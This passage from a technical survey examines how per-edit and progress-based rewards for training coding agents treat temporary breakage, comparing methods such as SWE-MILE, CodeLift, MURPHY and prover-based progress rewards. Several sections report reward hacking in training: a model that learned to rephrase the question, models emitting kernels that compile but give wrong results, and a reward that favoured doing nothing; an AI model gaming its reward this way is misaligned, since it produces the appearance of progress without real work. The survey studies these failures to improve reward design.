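Cui and colleagues' system, SWE-MILE, uses mostly local credit with a small forward-looking part. For repairs, its potential is 0.2 times the test formula from the previous section plus 0.05 times the share of relevant files that the agent has found and read. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in search results and as 1 once the agent has seen its contents.

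SWE-MILE keeps a second copy of the project so that it can score every edit without holding up the agent. When an action changes the files, the system repeats the action in the copy and runs the tests there while the agent carries on. Cui and colleagues call this a shadow probe. Each probe takes about nine seconds, but most of that overlaps with the agent's next actions, so all the probes together lengthen an attempt by only about two seconds.

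Each step, whether or not it changes the code, then gets:

credit for a step = its own change in potential + 0.2 × (0.9 × the next change + 0.81 × the one after that + …)

The part in brackets is called backward credit. It is meant to reward earlier steps, such as finding the right file, that made later progress possible.

Finally, the system adds this credit to an outcome advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other 15 attempts at the same task. A successful attempt gets an outcome advantage of 1 if no other attempt succeeds, 0.53 if eight of the 16 succeed, and 0.067 if 15 do. SWE-MILE drops groups in which all 16 attempts have the same result.

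Suppose an edit breaks 10% of the pass-to-pass tests, and another edit repairs them three steps later. The test formula falls by 0.1 because at least one test fails, and by another 0.05 because 10% of them do. Multiplying the total by 0.2 gives a change of −0.03. If nothing else changes, the two edits get:

- breaking edit: −0.03 + 0.2 × 0.9³ × 0.03 ≈ −0.026
- repairing edit: +0.03

The breaking edit gets back only about 15% of what it lost. Full forward-looking credit would return all of it.

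The breaking edit ends up with more, about +0.004, if the repair also makes every fail-to-pass test pass and is therefore worth 0.23. But the steps between the two edits include searches and test runs as well as other edits, and only about one action in 12 changed the files in Cui and colleagues' training run. If the same repair comes 12 steps later, the breaking edit gets −0.017.

These amounts are small compared with the outcome advantage. Even in a group with 15 successes, a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.067, so an edit with a credit of −0.026 still has a positive total advantage and becomes more likely.

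The penalty is larger if the program stops compiling. The table below applies the formula to the currency example, assuming that the edits follow one another directly, that every test fails while the program does not compile, and that the fail-to-pass tests pass once all four callers show the right currency.

| Edit | Direct route | Default-value route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.078 | +0.026 |
| 2 | +0.047 | +0.029 |
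| 3 | +0.052 | +0.032 |
| 4 | +0.058 | +0.036 |
| 5 | +0.320 | +0.200 |
| 6 | – | 0 |

The second through fifth edits on the direct route each get more credit than their counterparts on the default-value route. But the model chooses between the routes at the first edit, where the default-value route gets about 0.10 more credit. The credit therefore makes the model less likely to start the direct route, though it encourages the model to finish that route once it has started.

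The outcome advantage cannot correct this when both routes succeed, because it is the same for both. In a group with 15 successes, the first edit on the direct route has a slightly negative advantage, about −0.01.

Here the safe route needs only one extra edit, so preferring it does little harm. The formula applies the same penalty when the safe route is long or does not exist.

### Results and the effect of larger weights

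Cui and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on repairs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer tasks. They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Outcome only | 59.4% | 34.7% |
| SWE-MILE without the test part | 60.7% | 35.8% |
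| SWE-MILE without backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| SWE-MILE without the file part | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% |

The full method also shortened attempts on SWE-bench Pro from about 116 turns to 78, compared with training on the outcome alone.

Removing the test part lowered the results most, but this removes both the reward for fixing tests and the penalty for breaking them, so it does not show that the penalty helps. Backward credit added 2.4 points on one collection and 1.0 on the other. Most steps are searches and other actions that leave the code unchanged, so the gain may come from rewarding those steps and have little to do with edits that temporarily break something.

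When Cui and colleagues increased the weight of either part, success rates first rose and then fell, and the fall was steeper for the test part. They suggest that overly strong signals "may suppress exploration".

The currency example shows how this could happen. With five times the weight on tests, the first edit on the direct route would get −0.39. That would outweigh the outcome advantage in any group where 11 or more of the 16 attempts succeed, so training would discourage the edit even in successful attempts. But the experiment measured success rates, not which edits the models made, so it does not confirm this explanation.

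### Larger penalties when building a whole project

For building a whole project, SWE-MILE leaves out the file part and uses the capped reward from the previous section. Each test counts for 0.1, and an edit can gain at most 0.3 and lose at most 0.6. The table shows each edit's reward without backward credit.

| What the agent does | Breaking edit | Repairing edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks 6 tests, restores them in one edit | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
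| Breaks 20 tests, restores them in one edit | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Breaks 20 tests, restores them three at a time | −0.6 | six of +0.3, one of +0.2 | +1.4 |

This is arithmetic from the published formula, and Cui and colleagues do not report an agent that behaved this way.

Local credit discourages an agent from starting the loop in the third row. Training would reinforce the repairing edits, but the breaking edit would still get −0.6, and backward credit could return at most 0.54 of that, however many small repairs followed. The same penalty also discourages the first edit of a useful deep change.

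The penalty of 0.6 is also about 23 times as large as the one in the 10% example, while the outcome advantage is still at most 1. A larger model trained this way scored 33.1 on NL2Repo-Bench, a test of building projects from a description, compared with 28.0 for a model trained on the outcome alone. The published ablations cover only repairs, so the effect of the caps is unknown. SWE-MILE also tests some consecutive edits to the same files only once and splits the result equally among them, but the table does not account for this.

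### Sharing gains but not losses

*WorkRover* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for office work, such as revising reports and spreadsheets. Automatic checks score the files before and after each turn. When the score rises, the method credits at least half of the gain to the turn that raised it and divides the rest equally among earlier turns whose results that turn directly used. For example, a turn that read a table can receive part of the credit when a later turn uses the table to calculate a correct figure. When the score falls, the method assigns the whole loss to the turn that lowered it.

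On the deep path, suppose each edit uses the work of all the edits before it, and that turns share as much as the rule allows. The first edit then gets half of the second edit's gain and a quarter of the third's:

- first edit: −0.30 + 0.05 + 0.075 = −0.175
- second edit: 0.05 + 0.075 = +0.125
- third edit: +0.15

A breaking edit receives credit for at most half of the later gains, so its total credit is positive only if the final improvement over the original score is larger than the initial drop. If a program with a test score of 0.90 stops compiling, its breaking edit cannot meet this condition, because the drop is 0.90 and the improvement is at most 0.10.

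As in SWE-MILE, this credit is added to an outcome advantage, which may outweigh it. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the best strategy stays the same. They also note that writing something and then reverting it can still affect training. The two changes cancel out in the total, but they belong to different turns, and training adjusts each turn separately.

Their method outperformed outcome-only training on all five benchmarks they used. The gain was 5.7 percentage points on AutomationBench, which tests workflows across several applications. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule about losses, and the tasks were not mainly programming.

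There is also a good argument for judging some edits by their immediate effect, because a successful attempt can contain harmful edits, and forward-looking credit may reward them if the agent later recovered. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for edits that an agent makes after noticing a problem and writing a diagnosis. During training, its system runs the tests after every edit. A group of corrective edits passes a local check if it follows the diagnosis, makes at least one test pass and breaks none. A language model judges whether the edits caused the changes in the tests.

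The check only decides whether the edits share in the attempt's result. With the advantages from the earlier example of eight attempts, two of them successful, corrective edits would get:

| Local check | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | +0.75 | 0 |
| Not passed | 0 | −0.25 |

On SWE-bench Pro, a model trained this way solved 57.3% of tasks, compared with 54.5% for training on the outcome alone and 55.7% for an adaptation of the backward credit in *MURPHY*. When Xu and colleagues removed the check on corrective edits, the result fell to 54.0%, so local evidence helped.

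The rule is more lenient towards temporary breakage than a check on each edit would be, because it compares test results before and after a whole group of corrective edits. An agent can break the program within the group without penalty if it repairs the program by the end.

### When one turn can fix everything

Purely local credit would be enough if the agent could always recover from a mistake in its next turn. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) argue that the agent can do this in a common kind of coding task, which they call "one-step recoverable". In each turn, the agent writes a complete program and sees the results of some tests, until a program passes those tests or the turns run out.

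The argument has three steps:

1. Whether a program is correct depends only on the problem and the program, not on earlier attempts.
2. After any wrong program, the best next move is therefore the same, to write a correct one.
3. Since all wrong programs leave equally good prospects, the model can concentrate on making the current program correct and ignore later turns.

Chen and colleagues train on each turn separately for this reason, and they express the idea as a bound. Under the best possible strategy, no action has an advantage below −1, so one bad turn loses at most the value of one correct program. Jain and colleagues also prove that, for their training method, the total loss from imperfect imitation grows in proportion to the number of turns. In tasks where an early mistake can spoil everything after it, the loss can grow with the square of the number of turns.

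The second step describes an ideal programmer. A real model may be more likely to succeed after a failure that reveals the bug than after one that reveals nothing, which is why *MURPHY* gives credit to failed programs. When Ekbote and colleagues gave models three tries at each exercise, their method did better than Jain and colleagues' on both HumanEval and MBPP, but the methods also differ in other ways.

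Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot always recover in one turn, for example after misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding of the problem. They train only on attempts that contain at least one correct program. Their method raised the success rate by 27.4 points on problems where between a quarter and half of the original attempts contained a correct program, but by only 5.8 points, to 7.9%, on problems where fewer than a quarter did.

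The second step fails even for an ideal programmer if a single edit is too small to finish the change, as on the direct route in the currency example. Broken states then also differ in their prospects, which immediate rewards do not reflect. Updating one caller brings the change closer to completion, but the program still does not compile, so its test score stays at zero. Undoing the first edit immediately restores the original score of 0.90. A model trained only on immediate rewards would therefore learn to undo the change when it should finish it.

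## Whether these rewards lead models to small, local edits

The worry about per-edit rewards combines three claims:

1. The reward penalises temporary breakage.
2. Training on the reward changes how a model edits code.
3. The change is towards shallow edits, which treat a symptom in one place and leave the program's structure as it was.

Many rewards penalise breakage, as their published formulas show. There is some evidence that such rewards change models' behaviour, but hardly any on whether they lead models to make shallower edits.

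A reward that discourages long changes is easy to write. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) includes a hand-written reward that deducts 0.15 for five edits in a row. Both routes in the currency example would receive this penalty unless the agent interrupted the edits to run a test or read a file. But the paper does not train a model on this reward, so it provides no evidence about how the reward would affect a model's behaviour.

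Even if a penalty for breakage does change behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by choosing a shallow change, taking a safe detour such as the default value, or making the whole change in one large edit, which is the opposite of a small, local one. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings from real projects. In the runs they examined, GPT-5.2 made targeted changes one at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the project. Such commands leave few intermediate versions to penalise, but they can do lasting damage. Given detailed instructions, Sonnet avoided a major rise in test failures on 43% of tasks and GPT-5.2 on 76%.

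### A reward that favoured doing nothing

*CodeLift* provides the clearest evidence that a test-based reward can change behaviour. Xu and colleagues trained the same model with several rewards, including the raw pass rate, which is the share of all tests that the final program passes. The run with that reward collapsed, which they defined as scoring below the untrained model for 30 training steps in a row. Its last evaluation was at step 50, while the successful runs continued to step 200.

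To find out why, they took patches from the run with their own reward and scored them under both rules. They compared the average reward lost by patches that broke more groups of related tests than they fixed with the average reward gained by patches that fixed more than they broke. Under the raw pass rate, the loss was 3.71 times the gain. Under their own reward, which gives less weight to tests that most attempts pass, it was 1.08 times.

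The raw pass rate gives every test the same weight, so the imbalance comes from how many tests change at once. Pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests, and one mistake can break many of them. Suppose a change succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails, with gains and losses of average size, while leaving the program alone earns nothing. The change is worth trying if:

p > 3.71 × (1 − p), which gives p > 0.79

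With a ratio of 1.08, the threshold is 0.52.

A program with 100 pass-to-pass tests and five fail-to-pass tests shows the problem. The table includes another reward that Xu and colleagues tried, the harmonic mean of the two pass rates. This reward is 2fp ÷ (f + p), where f is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass and p is now the share of pass-to-pass tests that pass.

| Final program | Raw pass rate | Harmonic mean | Pass/fail |
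|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes 2 of 5, breaks 5 of 100 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Passes everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The partial repair scores lower than doing nothing under the raw pass rate, but well above it under the harmonic mean. The run with the harmonic mean did not collapse, and its model solved 34.45% of SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as with a pass/fail reward (34.63%). The model trained with CodeLift's own reward solved 38.30%. Balancing the two kinds of test therefore seems to prevent the collapse, though it did not improve on the pass/fail reward. Xu and colleagues trained this model only once with each reward, so chance may explain some of the differences.

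Training reinforces patches that have a positive advantage. Just before the raw pass-rate run ended, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. Such a patch can have a positive advantage if other attempts do worse. For example, if four of eight attempts leave the score at 0.95 and the other four lower it to 0.75, the average is 0.85 and each of the first four has an advantage of +0.10. In the run with CodeLift's reward, 81.6% of the positive advantage went to patches that raised the pass rate.

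Xu and colleagues conclude that the raw pass rate encourages a model to be too conservative, but they do not report whether the model's patches became smaller or touched fewer files. An empty patch, a harmless comment and a large rewrite that fixes nothing could all leave the pass rate unchanged. The collapse is good evidence that the reward changed the model's behaviour, but it does not show that the model moved towards small, local edits.

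This reward scores only the final program, so it does not penalise breakage that the agent repairs. It is still closely related to some per-edit rewards. If a developer rewarded each edit by the change in the raw pass rate and compared whole attempts at a task, each attempt would get the same advantage as in the collapsed run, because all attempts start from the same score. Local credit would also penalise temporary breakage.

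The comparison is weaker for SWE-MILE's repair reward, which scores fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests separately. Before weighting, fixing every fail-to-pass test adds 1 and breaking every pass-to-pass test subtracts 0.6. Cui and colleagues found that success rates fell when the test part of the reward had too much weight, but they did not measure the size of the edits.

### Choosing actions with a step-level reward

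A reward can also change an agent's behaviour without further training of the agent. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) trained a separate model on more than 15,000 recorded steps to predict how useful each step would be. The reward it learned to predict combined several signs of progress, such as opening a relevant file, changing the right file, getting good test results and not repeating an action. While the agent worked, this model scored several possible next actions, and the agent took the one with the highest score.

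On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average number of steps fell from 15.2 to 12.2. The number of solved tasks fell from 57 to 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reward also predicted success poorly, averaging 0.489 on solved tasks and 0.482 on unsolved ones.

Dihan and Khan suggest that a reward like this can bias agents towards "locally consistent but incomplete solutions". This is close to the claim that such rewards lead to shallow edits, but their study did not measure patch size or completeness. Most of an agent's steps do not change any code, so a shorter attempt may reflect less searching or testing rather than smaller edits. Shorter attempts are also not always worse. SWE-MILE cut turns on SWE-bench Pro by about a third and raised the success rate.

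### What agents change in real projects

If agents strongly prefer shallow edits, the code they contribute to real projects should also show it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 3,907 commits to Java projects in which an agent's stated aim was to refactor. These commits contained 32,611 individual refactorings, which the table compares with figures for human developers from an earlier study.

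| Level | What changes | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Only the visible outline of a class, method or field, such as its name or parameters | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium | Both the outline and the code inside | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | Only the code inside, such as the name of a local variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

The share of refactorings that were low-level was only 3.2 percentage points higher for agents than for humans. Variable renaming, which made up 7.6% of the agents' refactorings and 3.3% of the humans', more than accounts for the difference. More than half of the agents' refactorings were high-level, although *SWE-Bench ProMax* cites this study as evidence that agents perform only low-level edits.

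These levels are also a poor measure of depth. Renaming a method, which a modern editor can do automatically, counts as high-level, while moving part of a method into a new one counts as medium-level. In the agents' commits, medium-level refactorings shortened a class by a median of about 15 lines, and high-level ones hardly changed its size.

Horikawa and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Low-level changes need less knowledge of the whole system, and developers may be giving agents the routine cleanup. The mix of agents may also matter, since OpenAI's Codex produced about 89% of the Java commits they sampled from.

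*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because humans and agents worked on the same 128 Java problems. Refactoring was not the main goal of any problem, but 36.7% of the human patches and 21.4% of the agents' patches included some. Agents tended to move part of an expression into a new variable, while humans more often moved code into a new method.

This is better evidence that agents make smaller structural changes than humans do. However, the study covers models from 2024 and 2025, compares successful human fixes with agent patches that often failed, and does not show that training rewards caused the difference. Tian and colleagues also describe an extreme case in the other direction, in which an agent asked to remove three lines of unused code changed 16,881 lines across 89 files.

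According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), agents that fix performance problems change several files for a single purpose more often than humans do, but make only a small edit in each. The number of files changed is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent has improved a program's structure.

### Tasks that require a deep change

Several recent benchmarks require large structural changes. *SWE-Bench ProMax* uses refactorings from real projects, which change 11.5 files on average, and Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* includes refactoring tasks written by engineers. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), agents must move a whole project to a new language, framework, platform or build system. In *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), they must make code faster without changing its behavior. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives an agent 5 to 15 requests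 in a row, each building on code the agent wrote earlier.

| Source | Tasks | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench ProMax* | 170 | 41.2% | GPT-5.2 |
| Scale AI | 70 | 54.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 20 | 47.0 out of 100 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | 40.0% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Zeng and colleagues | 69 | 18.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The models in the first row are older than the others, so current models would probably do better there. Even so, these scores are far below the roughly 80% that agents reach on SWE-bench Verified.

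When the instructions clearly require a deep change, agents are much more likely to attempt it and break something than to avoid it, so a low score does not mean that an agent avoided the change. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, agents completed the migration in 340 of 520 runs but broke some existing behaviour in 252 of those. They preserved the program's behaviour without completing the migration in only 30 runs, and failed to do either in the remaining 150.

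The results of *SWE-Bench ProMax* fit the worry better. About 90% of the human solutions changed no more than 20 files, while about 90% of those from the two models analysed changed no more than about 10. In failed attempts, agents often edited some code, saw tests fail and undid the edit, without reaching the other files that needed changing. A model trained only on immediate rewards would also learn to undo half-finished changes. But an agent that doesn't know how to proceed might do this too, and the study does not report how developers rewarded these models during training.

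Scale AI found another kind of unfinished work. With a simple set of tools, models passed all the tests on 65–75% of tasks, but even the stronger models met all the required criteria for structure and cleanup on only about 55%. A common fault was copying code into a new shared module and leaving the old version in place, which resembles a parallel change that stops before the last step. Per-edit rewards based on tests don't encourage that step. In the currency example, deleting the default value earned no credit under SWE-MILE's formula.

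### Other causes of shallow edits

An outcome reward based on tests also gives no credit for deleting the old version, because the deletion does not change the final test results. In the migration tasks, the tests check that the program behaves as it did originally, so an untouched project passes all of them. A model trained only on such tests could learn to leave structural work undone even if nothing penalised temporary breakage.

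Deep changes are also harder to get right. Tian and colleagues found that agents' patches were less likely to compile or solve the problem when the patches included refactorings of whole methods. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) describes research in which the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points when tasks added structural requirements, such as prescribed layers. As long as a model is bad at deep changes, an outcome reward will discourage them too.

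The training tasks may give models too little practice with larger changes. In SWE-bench Verified, 86% of the tasks require changes to only one file, and most of the tasks used to train CodeLift were similar. Even so, CodeLift's success rate on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which often involve several files, rose from 12.2% to 20.2%.

A model may also make small edits simply because it learned in training to follow prompts that ask for them. The prompt that Xu and colleagues used in training told the agent to make "the minimal changes", and an example task from Scale AI uses the same words.

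Thillen and colleagues scored each refactoring by how closely it matched the one human programmers had chosen, and gave zero if it caused a major rise in test failures. GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% with detailed instructions. With only a short hint about the area to improve, it scored 7.9%, and agents sometimes added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of imports. When GPT-5.2 wrote a plan first, its patches were two to three times larger and its score rose to 15.1%. Planning made the edits larger without any retraining, so the small edits were partly a result of how the model approached the task.

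Users can also push agents towards many small, pointless edits. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents that had recognised that their work was complete started editing again when the user asked them to continue. GPT-5.4 then removed up to 13 of its own earlier additions per codebase.

The software around a model has a large effect too. GPT-5.2 solved 21.8% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench ProMax* with a minimal set of tools and 41.2% with a richer one. In *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026), a single agent with a good way to search the code completed 86% of a set of refactorings, while a team of agents completed 66%.

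Feedback about the real goal can also help. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 86.5% of attempts to speed up code within its original language preserved its behaviour, but only 17.8% also made it measurably faster. When agents received timing results over several turns, their overall success rate rose from 16% to 40%, which suggests that they had lacked information about which changes worked rather than being too cautious.

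### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of the penalty, researchers could train one model several times and change only the cost of a fall in the test score:

reward for an edit = rise in test score − k × fall in test score

With k = 1, the per-edit reward is simply the change, and with k = 2, losses count double. Every version would receive the same outcome reward, and one would receive no other reward. The prompt would contain no request for minimal changes.

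Each task would need a known shallow solution and a known deep one. Suppose a customer complains that an invoice shows pounds for an order in euros. The shallow solution adds a special case to the invoice page. The deep solution adds a currency parameter to the price function and updates all four callers. The hidden tests would check only the invoice in half of the tasks, so either solution would pass. In the other half, they would check all four callers, so only the deep solution would pass.

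The earlier example with a deep and a shallow path gives a prediction for tasks that only the deep solution can pass. If the agent finishes the deep path with probability p, that path earns more on average when:

p > (0.30k − 0.05) ÷ 1.30

| Cost of a fall (k) | Deep path is better if |
|---|---|
| 1 | p > 0.19 |
| 2 | p > 0.42 |
| 3 | p > 0.65 |
| 4 | p > 0.88 |

If the model can finish a change 30% of the time, training should favour the deep path when k = 1 and the shallow one when k = 2. The exact thresholds would depend on the test scores along each path and on the weight of the per-edit reward. But if the penalty matters, deep solutions should become rarer as k increases, first for the hardest changes and then for easier ones.

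The experiment would also need a comparison to show that breakage is the reason. Researchers could pair each task whose deep solution has to pass through broken states with a similar task whose deep solution can be reached without breakage by a route of about the same length. If deep solutions became rarer only in the tasks that require breakage, the penalty on broken states would be the likely cause. If they became equally rare in both, the model would have become more cautious in general, as may have happened in the collapsed CodeLift run.

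The size of an edit would have to stay fixed, for example at one function or one call. Otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by changing everything in a single patch. A second set of runs without this limit would show whether the penalty leads to shallow solutions or just to larger edits.

Researchers could identify which solution an agent chose by using automatic rules like those in *CodeTaste*, which look for patterns that should appear in the code or disappear from it. They could also count the broken versions and the edits that the agent undid. A follow-up request, as in *Multi-step SWE*, would test whether the shallow choice made later work harder. In the currency example, the request might be to add a fifth page that shows prices.

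The main obstacle is probably cost. Each full-length run in the main CodeLift comparison used 64 tasks per training step, with eight attempts at each, for 200 steps, or about 102,000 attempts in total. Testing five versions of the reward with three runs each would take about 1.5 million attempts. Researchers could save money with a smaller model and shorter tasks, but the model must be able to finish some of the deep changes at the start, because otherwise no version of the reward can teach it to prefer them.

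## Judging a broken state by where it can lead

A developer need not wait for that experiment to stop penalising useful breakage. Instead of checking whether the program works after an edit, the developer can estimate how likely the agent is to reach a correct program from there. An edit then earns the change in that chance:

progress = chance of success after the edit − chance of success before it

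Suppose a developer lets the agent continue ten times from the untouched program in the currency example. Three attempts end in a correct program, and the other seven miss some of the callers. The developer then makes the currency parameter required, which stops the program from compiling, and lets the agent continue ten times from that state. Seven attempts now succeed, because the compiler lists every outdated call. The edit's reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, even though the program no longer compiles. The table continues the direct route with invented but plausible chances of success.

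| Edits made | Test score | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

Deleting a bracket by accident also drops the test score to zero, but the chance of success stays at about 0.30 because the agent will probably notice and put the bracket back. The accident therefore earns a reward of about zero, and so does breaking and repairing the program in a loop. Every sequence of edits that ends in success earns the same total reward, 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, whether or not it passes through broken states.

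The chance of success from a given state is a potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's sense. It also meets Schulman and colleagues' condition for unbiased local credit, which a test score does not. But nobody knows this chance, and every way of estimating it has a drawback.

### Sampling continuations

With ten continuations from each state, the +0.4 estimate above has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 170 continuations from each state.

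They also take a lot of computation. The average result of a group of attempts already estimates the chance of success at the start, and the tests determine the result at the end, but each version in between needs its own sample of continuations. With ten continuations per version, an attempt with four edits needs 30 extra runs and one with 27 edits needs 260. Each run is a session of searches, edits and tests, whereas one of Cui and colleagues' test probes takes about nine seconds.

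Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reduced this computation for mathematics problems by sampling continuations in advance and training a model to predict progress from the text of a solution. Reinforcement learning then needed only the predictions. Covering many different solutions worked better when the total number of samples was small, while drawing more continuations from each point to reduce noise worked better when it was larger.

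They also argue that a process reward should measure whether a step makes success more likely, not whether it is correct. A model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps before it finds the answer. The same reasoning supports rewarding a useful edit that breaks the build.

### Whose chance of success?

Setlur and colleagues point out that measuring progress by the agent's own chances of success, as in the currency example, gives the same training update as the outcome reward alone. Over enough attempts, training on the outcome reward already favours an action according to how much it raises those chances. Measuring progress directly can make the signal less noisy, but it doesn't change which edits training favours.

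An agent's own success rate is also a misleading way to judge an edit if the agent is weak. Suppose it cannot yet repair four callers in a row. All ten continuations from the broken program fail, while three of ten from the untouched program succeed by using a default value. The breaking edit then earns −0.3, even if the plan behind it is sound. If all continuations from both states fail, the edit earns 0 and the model learns nothing about it.

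Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a different policy, which they call a prover. One kind of prover makes K attempts with the agent's own model and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the prover can recognise a correct result, its chance is:

chance of success with K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

The table shows the progress such a prover would measure for an easy change and a hard one.

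| Agent's own chance, before and after the edit | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 70% | +0.40 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| 1%, then 5% | +0.04 | +0.15 | +0.53 |

A prover with 32 attempts succeeds from either state on the easy change, so its results don't distinguish them, but on the hard change it turns a barely visible improvement into a large one. A developer who wanted to encourage difficult refactorings would therefore need a stronger prover for them than for routine edits.

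A prover can also mislead if it is much better than the agent at repairing compile errors, because the agent then earns reward for breaking programs it cannot fix. To address this, Setlur and colleagues' theory requires that the prover distinguish clearly between the agent's possible steps, but that its ranking of them not conflict too much with the agent's own chances of success. They also keep the outcome reward, so an agent still loses reward if it starts refactorings and never finishes them.

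The results support using a prover of middling strength. When progress guided a search for solutions, a prover given four attempts worked better than one given two or 32. The best prover for a model with 9 billion parameters was a smaller model with 2 billion. In reinforcement learning, models trained with the progress reward were over seven percentage points more accurate than models trained on outcomes alone, and they learned five to six times as efficiently.

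The reward for each step has to be the change in the prover's chance of success, not the chance itself. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success, the model learned to only rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards. A coding agent could collect the same kind of reward by adding comments. None of these experiments involved code.

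### Passing later results back

A cheaper estimate uses what the agent itself did next. Baronio and colleagues' Kevin, the model that writes GPU kernels, learns this way, by adding discounted later scores to each turn's own. The version that keeps only the largest term works like this:

credit for a turn = the largest of its score, 0.4 × the next score, 0.16 × the one after that, …

When successive kernels score 0, 0.8 and 1.8, the first turn gets 0.61 under the sum and 0.32 under the maximum. The sum rewards a series of good kernels, while the maximum rewards a single excellent one.

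Baronio and colleagues tested Kevin on 100 new tasks, with 16 attempts of eight turns at each:

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Average speed of the best kernel, relative to the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 0.53 |
| Trained on single turns | 82% | 0.85 |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10 |

Training over several turns made the kernels faster but did not increase the number of tasks solved. Baronio and colleagues suggest that single-turn training discouraged risky optimisations and gave no reward for kernels one small fix away from working. Kevin, the model trained over several turns, was also given its earlier kernels and their test results during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of passing credit back to earlier turns. Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding kernels that merely compiled or ran, and the model then produced kernels that compiled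 but gave wrong results.

A factor of 0.4 suits turns that each produce a whole kernel better than it suits small edits. On the direct route in the currency example, the program becomes correct four edits after the one that breaks it. If only a correct program scores, the breaking edit gets 0.4⁴, or about 0.03, of the final score.

*MURPHY* avoids this by passing the best later result back without a discount. For programs that either pass or fail, this is close to using a prover that gets several attempts. With eight revisions, a failed program gets full credit 94% of the time if each revision has a 30% chance of success, and almost every time if each has a 70% chance, so the two get nearly the same credit on average. The difference is larger when success is unlikely. Programs whose revisions each have a 1% or 5% chance get full credit about 8% and 34% of the time, respectively. This fits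 the paper's finding that passing back the maximum helped a weaker model far more than a stronger one.

The averaging rule in *MURPHY* still partly penalizes breakage. A program that does not compile scores zero, and even if 70% of its revisions succeed, averaging the two gives it a credit of only 0.35.

On HumanEval and MBPP, models trained with the maximum solved up to 6.2 percentage points more exercises after three tries than those trained with the best rival method. However, the tree of programs grows quickly. Eight programs with eight revisions each make 72 programs in total, and five levels, enough for the direct route in the currency example, could require 37,448. *MURPHY* can discard nearly half of the 72 before updating the model, which shortens each training step by 21%, but it still has to generate and test them all.

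### Merging attempts into a graph

Attempts at the same task sometimes pass through the same state, and each is then evidence of how the others might turn out. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He et al., 2026) combines all attempts at a task into one graph. This graph is like the map of possible programs described earlier, but it contains only the states the agent has visited.

The method finds the shortest known route from each state to success. If every action costs one step, the reward for an action is:

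reward = ω^(1 + steps still needed afterwards)

Here ω (omega) is a number between 0 and 1. A state with no known route to success counts as one step further from success than the furthest state with a known route. The method then compares the action with the other actions that agents took from the same state, and adds the usual outcome advantage.

Suppose three attempts at the currency change begin with different edits. The first makes the parameter required and succeeds by the direct route. The second succeeds by way of a default value. The third adds a special case to the invoice page and fails. With ω = 0.8, the first edits earn:

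| First edit | Steps still needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make the currency required | 4 | 0.33 |
| Add a default value | 5 | 0.26 |
| Add a special case | none known, counted as 6 | 0.21 |

The edit that breaks the program earns the most because the direct route is the shortest. If a fourth attempt made the same edit and then gave up, that edit would still earn 0.33, because another attempt had completed the task from the same state. Outcome rewards would not credit it. In early training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Cheng and colleagues found that 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

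However, distance is an optimistic measure, because one lucky success makes a state look as promising as eight successes out of eight. It also ranks short routes above safe ones, so the default value scores lower even though it never breaks the program.

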